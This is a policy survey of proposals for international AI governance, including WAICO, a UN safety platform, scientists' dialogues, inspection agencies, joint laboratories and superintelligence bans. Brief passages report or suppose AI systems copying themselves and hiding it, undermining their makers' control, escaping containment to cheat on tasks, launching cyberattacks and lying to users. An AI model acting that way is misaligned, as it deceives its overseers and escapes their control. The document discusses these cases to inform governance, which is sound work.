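Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, among them Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). SESEC lists the resulting 37 members and classes 16 as Asian (including Russia), 13 as African, five as Latin American or Caribbean, and three as European (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any EU country.

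By November the organization had 38 members, according to Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, who did not name the newest one (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members account for nearly half of the world's population and territory. Adding up their populations gives a figure closer to 40% of the world total, and more than two fifths of those people live in China.

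China was the first to ratify the agreement, which the Standing Committee of its legislature approved on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Russia came next. On 18 November, Kazakov reported that the Russian government had accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China (*Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026).

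If Russia's acceptance counts as a ratification, as acceptance normally does, the agreement needs one more to enter into force. It was probably not yet in force in early December, although a third government may have ratified with less publicity. Because the threshold is low, WAICO could start work within weeks, but with three members it would hardly be global. Magliveras warns that its future will be "in the balance" if the other signatories are slow to ratify.

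### Critics and supporters

CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, published a collection of experts' reactions. One contributor says WAICO is built to normalise China's alternative to rights-based AI governance, and sees Serbia's membership as a warning to Europe. The contributor finds China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now, but thinks dismissing it would be a mistake.

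That description doesn't fit the members' behaviour well. Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights when it joined WAICO. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai only weeks after signing the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington, as Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) reported. These governments seem to want two suppliers rather than membership in a Chinese camp.

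President Tokayev of Kazakhstan told the Shanghai conference that he valued Xi's vision of a shared future for mankind, but warned that AI was arriving amid serious fragmentation and a lack of trust between the great powers, according to Vremya's *Токаев выступил на Всемирной конференции по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). He hoped to use AI for early warning of conflicts and for preventive diplomacy. Kazakhstan, a medium-sized country that borders both Russia and China, has good reason to want the great powers to get along. However, WAICO includes China but not the United States, the other power that matters most for AI.

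Other observers doubt that WAICO is a world body. The journal Le Grand Continent describes it as mainly a platform for countries of the South, especially those in the Belt and Road. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's site, notes that India has not joined, although Brazil, Russia and South Africa, its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies, have. It suggests that Pakistan's membership put India off, after Pakistan relied heavily on Chinese weapons in the two countries' last armed clash, and that India prefers to follow European regulation anyway. India is the most populous country in the Global South, so its absence weakens China's claim to be answering the South as a whole.

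Guo, replying for the Foreign Ministry, said that China hoped more countries would join and that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation with the Global South. This is a fair answer to the charge of exclusiveness, but it does little to settle whether members will have a real say or end up using Chinese standards by default. SESEC regards that question as open.

They could end up there without the Council ever passing a rule. If WAICO trains a country's officials in Shanghai, introduces its ministries to Chinese suppliers and helps its programmers build on a Chinese open model, the country's later purchases will have to work with what it already has, and its technical standards will tend to follow. Another CEIAS contributor suggests that treating WAICO as a norm-setting body may be "the wrong starting point". If so, the agreement's modest legal powers are a poor guide to WAICO's influence,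 and the matching of supply with demand in Article 3 may matter more than the alignment of rules.

Magliveras cites a suggestion by A. Basu, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that China will also use WAICO's work to shape discussions at the UN. He asks how the UN could leave WAICO out of its Global Dialogue, or ignore its work if the UN's scientific panel were ever told to draft a legal instrument. The panel is very unlikely to be given that task, because its present terms don't allow it to prescribe policy. WAICO is more likely to have influence through the Dialogue. Its members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, and they could arrive in New York next May with a common position on capacity-building, which governments already put ahead of safety.

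None of this gives the United States and China more reason to trust each other's laboratories. WAICO gives American officials no way to learn what Chinese developers are training, and American companies are outside it. In stag hunt terms, China's membership should hardly change American estimates of whether China will pace.

The Council could still give the organisation more to do on safety without amending the agreement, because it can create subsidiary bodies by consensus or a two-thirds vote. One such body could be a voluntary version of Huang's evaluation facility. Members will probably first show whether they want anything like it at the Council's opening session. Tokayev has offered to host that session in Astana, according to Ak Zhaiyk's *Токаев предложил провести в Астане первое заседание Всемирной организации по ИИ*.

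## A UN-centred safety framework proposed by Chinese and foreign scientists

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), written mostly in Beijing, covers dangerous AI in much more detail than the WAICO agreement, which has very little on it. It proposes putting the UN in charge, through a platform that would set safety standards, gather warnings about frontier models and coordinate a halt to dangerous experiments in an emergency. Zeng Yi is the researcher who wants developers to go slowly, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge. The report is dated November 2025 and appeared on the preprint server arXiv a year later.

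They led the work for a committee of the World Internet Conference. China's internet regulator and the government of Zhejiang province started the conference in Wuzhen in 2014. It has been a formal international organisation based in Beijing since 2022. People from more than 40 organisations contributed text or comments, including the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, an AI developer. Foreign contributors include the computer scientist Wendy Hall of Southampton and Anna Abramova of a Moscow university that trains diplomats. Nobody from an American AI developer took part, and everyone in the writing group works for a Chinese institution or the conference.

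Much of the plan's wording is the Chinese government's, including the complaints about export controls and exclusive "small cliques" of countries, but the plan is not government policy. Staff of large Chinese technology companies put their names to it even though it includes the possibility of suspending AI research. Some of them may only have commented on a draft.

### Four problems

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh begin their plan with safety, warning that AI could escape human control and threaten human survival. They also warn that negotiators take years to agree on rules while the technology changes by the month. They cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Those figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the increase probably reflects more news coverage of AI.

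Inclusiveness comes next. Rich countries write the standards, and poorer ones bear the cost of complying with them. Relative to income, African countries often pay 10 to 30 times as much as developed ones for AI chips. The remedies include development funds and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. Leading developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models, and the people affected would have a right to supervise. (The report puts American private investment in AI in 2024 at $10.91 billion and China's at $930 million. Both figures are ten times too low, since the Stanford index it cites has $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion.)

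The third problem is that so many governments, companies and laboratories are involved in AI that each can leave responsibility for governing it to the others. The framework would therefore require companies to accept safety audits and disclose information, and an arbitration procedure would settle disputes.

The last problem is division between states. The report blames this on export controls and technology blockades, which it also describes as ineffective. American officials defend the controls as a security measure, so they are unlikely to consider this diagnosis neutral. The report calls for international rules on chips and computing power that would prevent misuse and also give more countries access. Wider access is in tension with the safety chapter, because it would give more countries the means to train a dangerous model.

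### The platform and its powers

The UN General Assembly would give the platform its mandate, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies would help run it. The platform would coordinate the UN's scattered work on AI, set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". States would take on binding duties later, through conventions.

That order follows from the law, because a General Assembly mandate would let the platform hold meetings and publish standards but would not oblige any state to admit an inspector. A convention could oblige the states that ratified it to do so, but the United States has already refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh don't discuss the platform's budget, its voting rules, or what would happen if one of the two leading AI powers stayed out. They suggest regular public assessments, which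 would damage the reputation of countries that break their commitments.

The appendix lists more than twenty mechanisms, each with a precedent from another field. Four would matter most in a crisis. Suppose a company discovers in testing that its unreleased model can copy itself to outside computers and hide the fact that it has.

**Early warning.** Ideally, other countries would have been warned of this. A cross-border network would track what frontier models can do, developers would share information about their models' capabilities and safety incidents, and experts would regularly run joint tests and publish the results. Somebody would then have to declare that the trend had become dangerous. The UN's Scientific Panel is the nearest candidate because the plan has it support an early-warning system, but the plan doesn't assign anyone to issue the warning. It also doesn't set a level of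 capability that would trigger a warning, or give governments any duty when they receive one.

Under the plan's proposal for cross-border reporting, a company would assess its model against standard indicators and share the result. The company would therefore start the process itself, presumably by telling its own government, which would tell the others. The plan does not define a high-risk model, set a deadline or explain how a company could report without revealing trade secrets. One of the precedents is the convention that requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident whose effects may cross a border. Neighbouring countries can also measure radiation themselves. In 1986, Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. Other countries may have nothing to measure if a model copies itself inside a private data centre.

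Governments would agree on a **shared risk scale**, modelled on the seven-level scale for nuclear events, so that "severe" meant the same in Washington as in Beijing. The rating would determine who handles a risk, with routine risks going to technical experts and the gravest to national leaders. But the plan has no levels or criteria, and no rule for who would assign ratings. The country where a nuclear event happened normally rates it, and has an obvious interest in a low number. The nuclear scale is also used for events that have already occurred, whereas the company in the example needs a rating for something that might happen.

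Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose that if a risk appeared catastrophic, states would jointly suspend the experiments, halt deployment of the model and freeze financial flows. They don't say who would identify the risk, how much evidence would be enough, whether the company's home state could refuse, or how anyone would confirm that the work had stopped. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's emergency committee, which advises the organisation's director-general on whether to declare an emergency. The director-general then issues recommendations that states may ignore, so the same procedure could not force a country to stop an experiment.

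### What the scientists' dialogues add

Some of the missing detail is in the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. The four founders are Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Other regular signatories are the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Zeng signed the first three statements, and Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the fourth.

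| Meeting | Main recommendation | Chinese signatories include | Western signatories include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Yao, Zhang, Zeng | Bengio, Russell |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers, or enables weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Yao, Zhang, Fu, Zeng | Hinton, Bengio, Russell |
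| Venice, September 2024 | Early-warning thresholds, safety cases, emergency preparedness and research on verification | Yao, Fu, Zeng | Hinton, Bengio, Russell |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design | Yao, Zhang, Fu | Hinton, Bengio, Russell |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao, Zhang | Bengio, Russell |

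The most detailed of these is International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the product of the Venice meeting. It proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to submit a *safety case*, an argument backed by quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already write safety cases. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under ordinary testing a model passes unless a tester finds a problem. Governments could also forbid further training or release until independent experts had approved the case.

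The Venice system at least makes clear who would decide what to do about the self-copying model. The developer would report to its national authority, outside experts would judge the safety case, and the authority would act. An international body would bring the national authorities together and ensure that each adopted minimum precautions, including a register of models, disclosure rules and "tripwires" that set off an agreed response. The authorities would also write a global contingency plan. States could punish a country that ignored the rules by restricting its access to their markets, a much stronger penalty than damage to its reputation.

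Nobody knows how to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced system. The Venice signatories concede that the science of controlling such systems doesn't exist yet. If governments enforced the requirement strictly, developers above the threshold would have to stop until it existed, so the rule might amount to a pause. If governments relaxed it, companies would probably submit their usual test results as safety cases. The signatories want the missing research paid for by funds that would grow to a significant fraction of world spending on AI research and development. The funds would also pay for ways of checking developers' claims, and eventually other states' claims, without exposing secrets.

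The later statements responded to what AI had started to do. The Shanghai signatories, who met days before the conference at which Li Qiang proposed WAICO, cited evidence that some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. The London statement, available in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is mostly about criminals and terrorists. Its signatories predicted that within a year even groups with minimal resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of a state. They asked for thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, and for a legal compact to replace voluntary promises. The United States and China may find it easier to start cooperating on this problem, because each would want to keep such tools from terrorists even if the other did nothing.

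Employees of Anthropic and of the Chinese developers Zhipu and StepFun have signed some of the statements, but as individuals, so the statements do not bind their companies. The organisers of the Beijing meeting said that officials "expressed enthusiasm" afterwards. Many scientists now want more than coordination. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes an open letter from October 2026. Hinton and Bengio also signed it, according to Nichols's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

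### Every country or a few

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would start with nearly every country and add binding duties later, whereas the Venice body would start with the states that have AI safety authorities, give them duties early, and become global in the long run.

One argument for a universal body is that countries have less reason to obey rules they had no say in, and only seven of the UN's 193 members have taken part in all of the main international initiatives on AI. Another is what the Chinese writers call the "barrel effect". Just as a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows, safety rules are limited by the least regulated country, because a developer who dislikes the rules can move to a country that has none.

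Universal bodies are slow, however. The EU's delegate noted in the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that the July 2026 meeting in Geneva was the first that all UN members had devoted to AI governance. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes six results for the Dialogue, including a common framework for evaluating frontier AI, and predicts that they will take several years and at least two sessions. That would produce an evaluation framework but not yet any inspectors. Most of the governments taking part would also prefer to discuss capacity-building.

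A club could have as few as two members. The London signatories give the leading AI jurisdictions, naming the United States and China, a particular responsibility to coordinate. Two governments can meet and keep secrets more easily than 193 can. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, world leaders discussed AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, and Xi and Trump then discussed it at the White House. But if the United States and China agreed on who could train frontier models, other countries might reasonably suspect them of protecting a shared monopoly.

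How many countries need to join depends largely on what the body is for. Only a few states could train a frontier model today, so a small group could at first limit frontier training nearly as well as a large one. It would have to add members as chips become cheaper and more countries acquire them. A small group would be less effective against biological attacks. The London signatories want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen every order, but a terrorist turned away by a supplier in one country can try another, so every country with a supplier would have to adopt the rule.

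The UN Security Council has only 15 members, but its decisions can bind all UN members. Bengio told the Council on 23 September 2026 that companies' AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had launched coordinated cyberattacks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Unlike the General Assembly, the Council could in principle order a halt to an experiment. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could act against one of their laboratories only with that government's consent.

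### Asking the public

Governments would make the decisions in all of these bodies. Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay of August 2026, wants ordinary people to have a say in what AI is for and what it should never do. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would consult them in three stages, each slower and more thorough than the last:

1. Chatbots would put the same questions to hundreds of millions of users, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months.
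2. Participants would discuss and correct the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
3. Citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums in each country would feed into a global citizens' assembly, which the UN would convene and which could amend or replace the draft.

The result would be a global constitution for AI with the same force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments that violated it would lose international standing and perhaps access to joint research and chips.

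Parts of this already work on a small scale. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week, and in 2022 Meta held online deliberations among almost 6,500 people in 32 countries. Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models may distort what people tell them. The Economist compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, the services whose reach Landemore cites, are also not officially available in mainland China. Landemore hopes Chinese companies will join, but without them the first stage would miss about a sixth of the world's people.

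A month later Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, gave such an assembly a more ambitious purpose. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister. Landemore and Tang argue that the AI race is a stag hunt, and that rivals need verification and a witness all sides believe in order to reassure one another. Evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government, but an assembly independent of companies and governments might.

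As a witness, the assembly would not sway a government that thinks it can win the race and control the result. It also could not replace verification, because it would need evaluators to tell it what was happening inside the laboratories. Beijing may not readily accept the assembly as neutral, because a Taiwanese ambassador helped design it.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests a more modest role for citizens' assemblies. They can develop sound norms about safety and responsibility, but they usually lack the expertise to work out why an AI system failed, and sharing the technical details with them could be dangerous. They are also poorly suited to emergencies that need a swift response. On that view, an assembly could help decide where to set red lines or how much risk counts as severe, but someone else would have to order an experiment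 suspended. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give citizens' deliberations a place in the UN's Global Dialogue, has published recommendations for the next session.

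## Proposals for an inspection agency or a joint research centre

Several proposals would create an international inspection agency, often described as an "IAEA for AI", to show governments what is happening inside other countries' AI laboratories. Neither a citizens' assembly nor the UN's Scientific Panel could do this. Other proposals would move the riskiest work into a laboratory that governments run together, a "CERN for AI". Both ideas would allow frontier AI development to continue, either under supervision or with fewer developers.

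In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of what international AI bodies might do. They listed eight functions, from safety research to control over chips, and grouped them into four bodies. They worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, so some of them were proposing oversight of their own employers.

| Body | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
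|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish a scientific position on benefits and risks | The IPCC | Little research to draw on, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The IAEA, and the bodies for civil aviation and money laundering | Getting states to join, and keeping standards up to date |
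| Frontier AI Collaborative | Get advanced AI to countries that lack it, perhaps by developing it | Gavi, and the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel | Useful models can also do harm, and recipients may lack the infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers compute and models for work on safety | CERN, and the ITER fusion project | Companies may refuse access, and their own safety teams may lose staff |

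The UN's Scientific Panel now does roughly what the Commission would have done, and WAICO promises some of what the Collaborative would have offered. No worldwide body resembles the other two.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about inspection because they thought monitoring would be very hard across major geopolitical divides, although the great powers might share an interest in safety. They also warned that the number of developers to watch could grow, because the cost of the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, which far more organisations could afford.

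### Belfield's four layers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a route from national rules to an agency with inspectors. Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, proposes four institutions, each building on the one before, with access to advanced chips as the reward for taking part in each.

Belfield's design depends on frontier training runs staying very large. He expected that a run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-4, in a data centre that uses as much power as a city of a million people. Such a site would be hard to hide, and only a handful of companies could afford one. He concedes that the case for the design would be much weaker if developers found better algorithms or could spread training across many sites.

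The bottom layer is domestic regulation. Before starting a training run above a compute threshold, which Belfield puts at 10²⁶ operations, a company would notify its government and, eventually, also submit a risk assessment. It would also have to protect the model from theft. Large data centres would report how customers use their chips, and regulators might in time refuse permission to train or release a model. The threshold would rise over time so that the rules applied only to the few largest projects. This would keep the burden low, but as developers learn to get the same results with fewer operations, a model as dangerous as today's best could later fall well below the threshold.

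On top of this, an International AI Agency would turn the national rules into common standards and check that companies and countries kept them. Like the IAEA, it would also help members use the technology, which would give countries without frontier companies a reason to join. At first, national AI safety institutes would test models and share the results, governments would agree on standards at the AI summits, and the agency would compare what companies published with what the rules required. Later, it would try remote monitoring and send auditors into data centres, who might check a few randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring hardware.

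The agency needs working national rules, because auditors cannot hold a company to a standard that its government has never adopted. Those rules are weaker in the United States now than when Belfield wrote. His proposal built on an executive order that required developers to report training runs above the threshold. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 only invites companies to cooperate.

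Critics of the IAEA comparison say that AI, unlike uranium, is intangible software. Belfield answers that training is tangible even if the finished model isn't, since it takes chips, buildings and electricity. This is a good answer for models in training, but not for stolen or published copies. An AI agency would also have a different task from the IAEA, which checks that nobody diverts nuclear technology to military purposes (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). The AI agency would have to judge whether a civilian project was dangerous in itself.

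Governments would also have to decide who sends the inspectors. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, compares the IAEA with the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Under the treaty, American inspectors watched the trucks leaving a Soviet missile plant while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Since most frontier training happens in the United States and China, mutual inspection could cover most of it without a world agency, but other countries would have to trust what the two powers reported.

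Belfield expects an agency of American allies that excludes China, citing hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at export controls, and Western fear of espionage. Such an agency could stop Britain and Japan from undercutting each other's safety rules, but it could not give Washington any information about Chinese laboratories.

Under the third layer, a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant, much as the NPT ties nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards. This would require a registry of who owns each chip, which Belfield thinks could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The supply chain runs through the United States and a few of its allies, and chips go out of date so quickly that nobody could rely on a stockpile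 for long.

Losing access to chips is a serious threat to countries with no other supplier, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, though Belfield expects them to resent it. But China makes some of its own chips, and its best models are only months behind the American ones after four years of export controls. Belfield argues that the agreement would still treat China better than the controls do, because a country that passed inspection could buy chips again. This would not help China if it could not join the inspection agency.

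The top institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. The project would need the chip agreement to direct scarce chips to it. The agency could oversee the project's work and monitor the finished models as licensed bodies in member countries use them. Belfield accepts that building all four institutions may take decades.

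### Certifying countries instead of companies

Belfield contrasts his proposed agency, which would monitor companies and data centres, with a 2023 proposal for an International AI Organisation that would audit governments. The organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. Certified countries would not import AI products from uncertified countries or export advanced chips to them.

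Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines rather than inspecting every aircraft itself. A country can refuse flights by airlines from another country whose oversight it considers inadequate, so governments that want their airlines to fly abroad have good reason to regulate them properly.

If a country let a company train a powerful model without safety testing, the auditors would report that the regulator had failed. The company would then lose foreign customers and its supply of chips, even if nobody had shown that its model was dangerous. The auditors would spend most of their time with officials and little in data centres, so companies would have less reason to worry about their secrets.

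The weakness is that everyone has to rely on the national regulator. That is reasonable when a government and its companies want different things, as when an airline wants to save money on maintenance, but much less so when the government itself wants to win the race. Auditors might find excellent rules and never learn that officials had quietly excused a favoured company. Trade penalties would also hurt the United States less, because it designs the leading chips and has a huge home market. The scheme also leaves out military AI, where its supporters expect slower progress. They hope civilian rules will serve as a testing ground.

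### A framework first, obligations later

Belfield's proposal starts with American allies and the existing export controls. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes starting with a broad treaty. Governments would first agree on objectives, principles and a Conference of the Parties, then negotiate separate protocols on subjects such as access, benefit-sharing, military AI and public safety. The UN's climate convention works this way, and Huang suggested much the same for WAICO.

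Separate protocols mean that a quarrel over sharing benefits need not hold up an agreement on safety. They also allow governments to sign the convention, which costs them little, and never finish the protocol that would restrain them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues therefore want the safety protocol early, if necessary among a core group of countries. It would oblige each state to keep unacceptably dangerous AI out of any territory it controls and to cooperate with verification. The rules would depend on the risk:

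1. AI with negligible risk would need no coordinated restrictions.
2. For manageable risks, developers and users would need a licence, which national regulators could issue under common standards.
3. Systems with a higher but still tolerable risk could be developed and run only in a joint international laboratory.
4. Nobody could develop systems with an unacceptable risk until better safety methods had reduced it.

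A council would take the political decisions, with a scientific commission to advise it and an agency to set standards and monitor states.

The main difficulty is that someone would have to estimate a system's risk before it existed. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite nuclear plants, where the chance of severe core damage must typically stay below one in 10,000 a year. If ten AI projects each carried that annual risk of a global catastrophe, the combined chance over ten years would be about 1%. Nobody can yet measure the risks of AI nearly that precisely, so governments would be negotiating over experts' guesses.

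A framework convention might be most useful in an emergency. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments with a convention already in force could then add a protocol without first agreeing on who meets and how they make decisions.

In two articles published on the website Just Security in November 2026, law professors Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly focus on the United States and China. They argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. To achieve it, they propose in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* constraints on both development and deployment that governments can verify and report and that independent auditors can check.

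In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint is rational only if cheating is punished, and audits would help to expose it. Audits would also help in a stag hunt, where each side prefers restraint as long as the others show it too, by assuring each side that the others are complying.

### A CERN for AI

CERN exists because particle accelerators became too expensive for individual universities and small countries. Belfield expected the same to happen with data centres. He estimated that a computing cluster would cost $10 billion to $100 billion for the GPT-6 generation and more than $1 trillion for the GPT-8 generation. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models without a joint public project, so cost alone has not yet forced developers to pool their resources.

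People use the name for several different projects. The most sweeping is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

| Proposal | Who would join | What they would pool | Would private frontier work stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project | Leading researchers and engineers | Compute, talent and access to models, for safety research | No |
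| Belfield's allied partnership | The United States, democratic allies and leading companies | Money, chips, energy and talent | Not at first, but possibly later |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues' joint laboratory | States that join the safety protocol | Research on systems too risky for competing developers | Yes, at the third level of risk |
| The Multinational AGI Consortium | Member states | All development of advanced AI | Yes |

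The likely members of Belfield's partnership include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has military uses and each side would fear theft. He therefore prefers to compare the partnership to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and private contractors and which became notorious for delays and overspending. The United States would make the decisions and mostly just consult its allies, whereas at CERN each member state has one vote. The allies would still have some leverage, because the chip supply depends on companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan, and an ally that felt ignored could withdraw.

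The partnership would begin with a pilot, building a cluster in the United States and training a frontier model. It would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, because other customers would already have ordered the current ones. Users in member countries could use the model online, or licensed bodies could run copies under tight security. Belfield compares this project with purely private and purely national ones on seven criteria. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he doesn't compare the partnership with a project that includes China.

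The obvious objection is that a centre adds another competitor if companies carry on as before. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ at 2, enmity at its maximum and no team aware of anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 33% with three teams and 50% with four. If the new centre instead absorbed two of the original three, only two teams would be left and the chance would fall to zero. The zero depends on the model's assumption that a careful enough team can always make its AI safe.

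Belfield answers that the project would work with companies from the start and let them profit from it. If the pilot succeeded, the project would grow and then absorb the remaining private and national efforts. Chipmakers would give it priority, and might eventually sell only to it for a fixed period. With most of the chips and talent in one place, the project would have a clear lead and could spend more time on safety. The race model also supports this, because in it a leader takes more care when its rivals can see that it is far ahead.

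But until the companies fold their projects in, the centre would compete with them for chips and staff. The companies have little reason to give up a profitable business, and Belfield himself notes that much of the value of American technology companies rests on their prospects in AI. China might also speed up when it saw its rivals merge. Belfield thinks an allied project would alarm Beijing less than a secret American one, because it would be hard to talk several governments and companies into a surprise attack. The partners would also need to tell one another about upcoming training runs and test results, and they could share an edited version of this information with China.

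A centre for safety research alone would avoid competing with AI companies, but it would depend on them for models to study. The other way to avoid competition is to make the joint laboratory the only one allowed to train large models from the outset. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* calls this an international monopoly and argues that it would need less invasive monitoring than restrictions on many developers. Inspectors would have to find out whether anyone else was training a large model, but not whether that model was safe. Countries might have to give up some national sovereignty, and China would have little reason to accept that for a laboratory that the United States controlled and Chinese scientists could not enter.

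## Proposals to cap or prohibit superintelligence by treaty

A joint laboratory with a monopoly could still build superintelligence if its members judged the risk acceptable. Campaigners for a prohibition want nobody to build it, whether in a company, an army or an international centre, until scientists can show that people would stay in control. Milder proposals would cap AI development and let governments raise the cap as safety methods improve.

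In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed an open letter that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

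Campaigners have since taken the idea to legislators. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

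Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants a treaty because a national ban would bind only the developers in that country. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that "No country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity." His claim holds if governments believe in the danger, but a government that expected to control superintelligence would still see an interest in building it first.

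### The case for stopping short

The case begins with how developers make AI. They use an automated process to adjust billions or trillions of numbers rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers why a model made a choice or what it would do in a situation unlike its training. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their makers' efforts.

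The first serious failure of a superintelligent system might be irreversible, so developers would have to make the system safe on the first attempt, using methods they could have tested only on weaker systems. Campaigners conclude that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build it.

Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that nuclear power regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. The 10% figure is a matter of opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. But the argument also holds for smaller risks, since few people would board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing.

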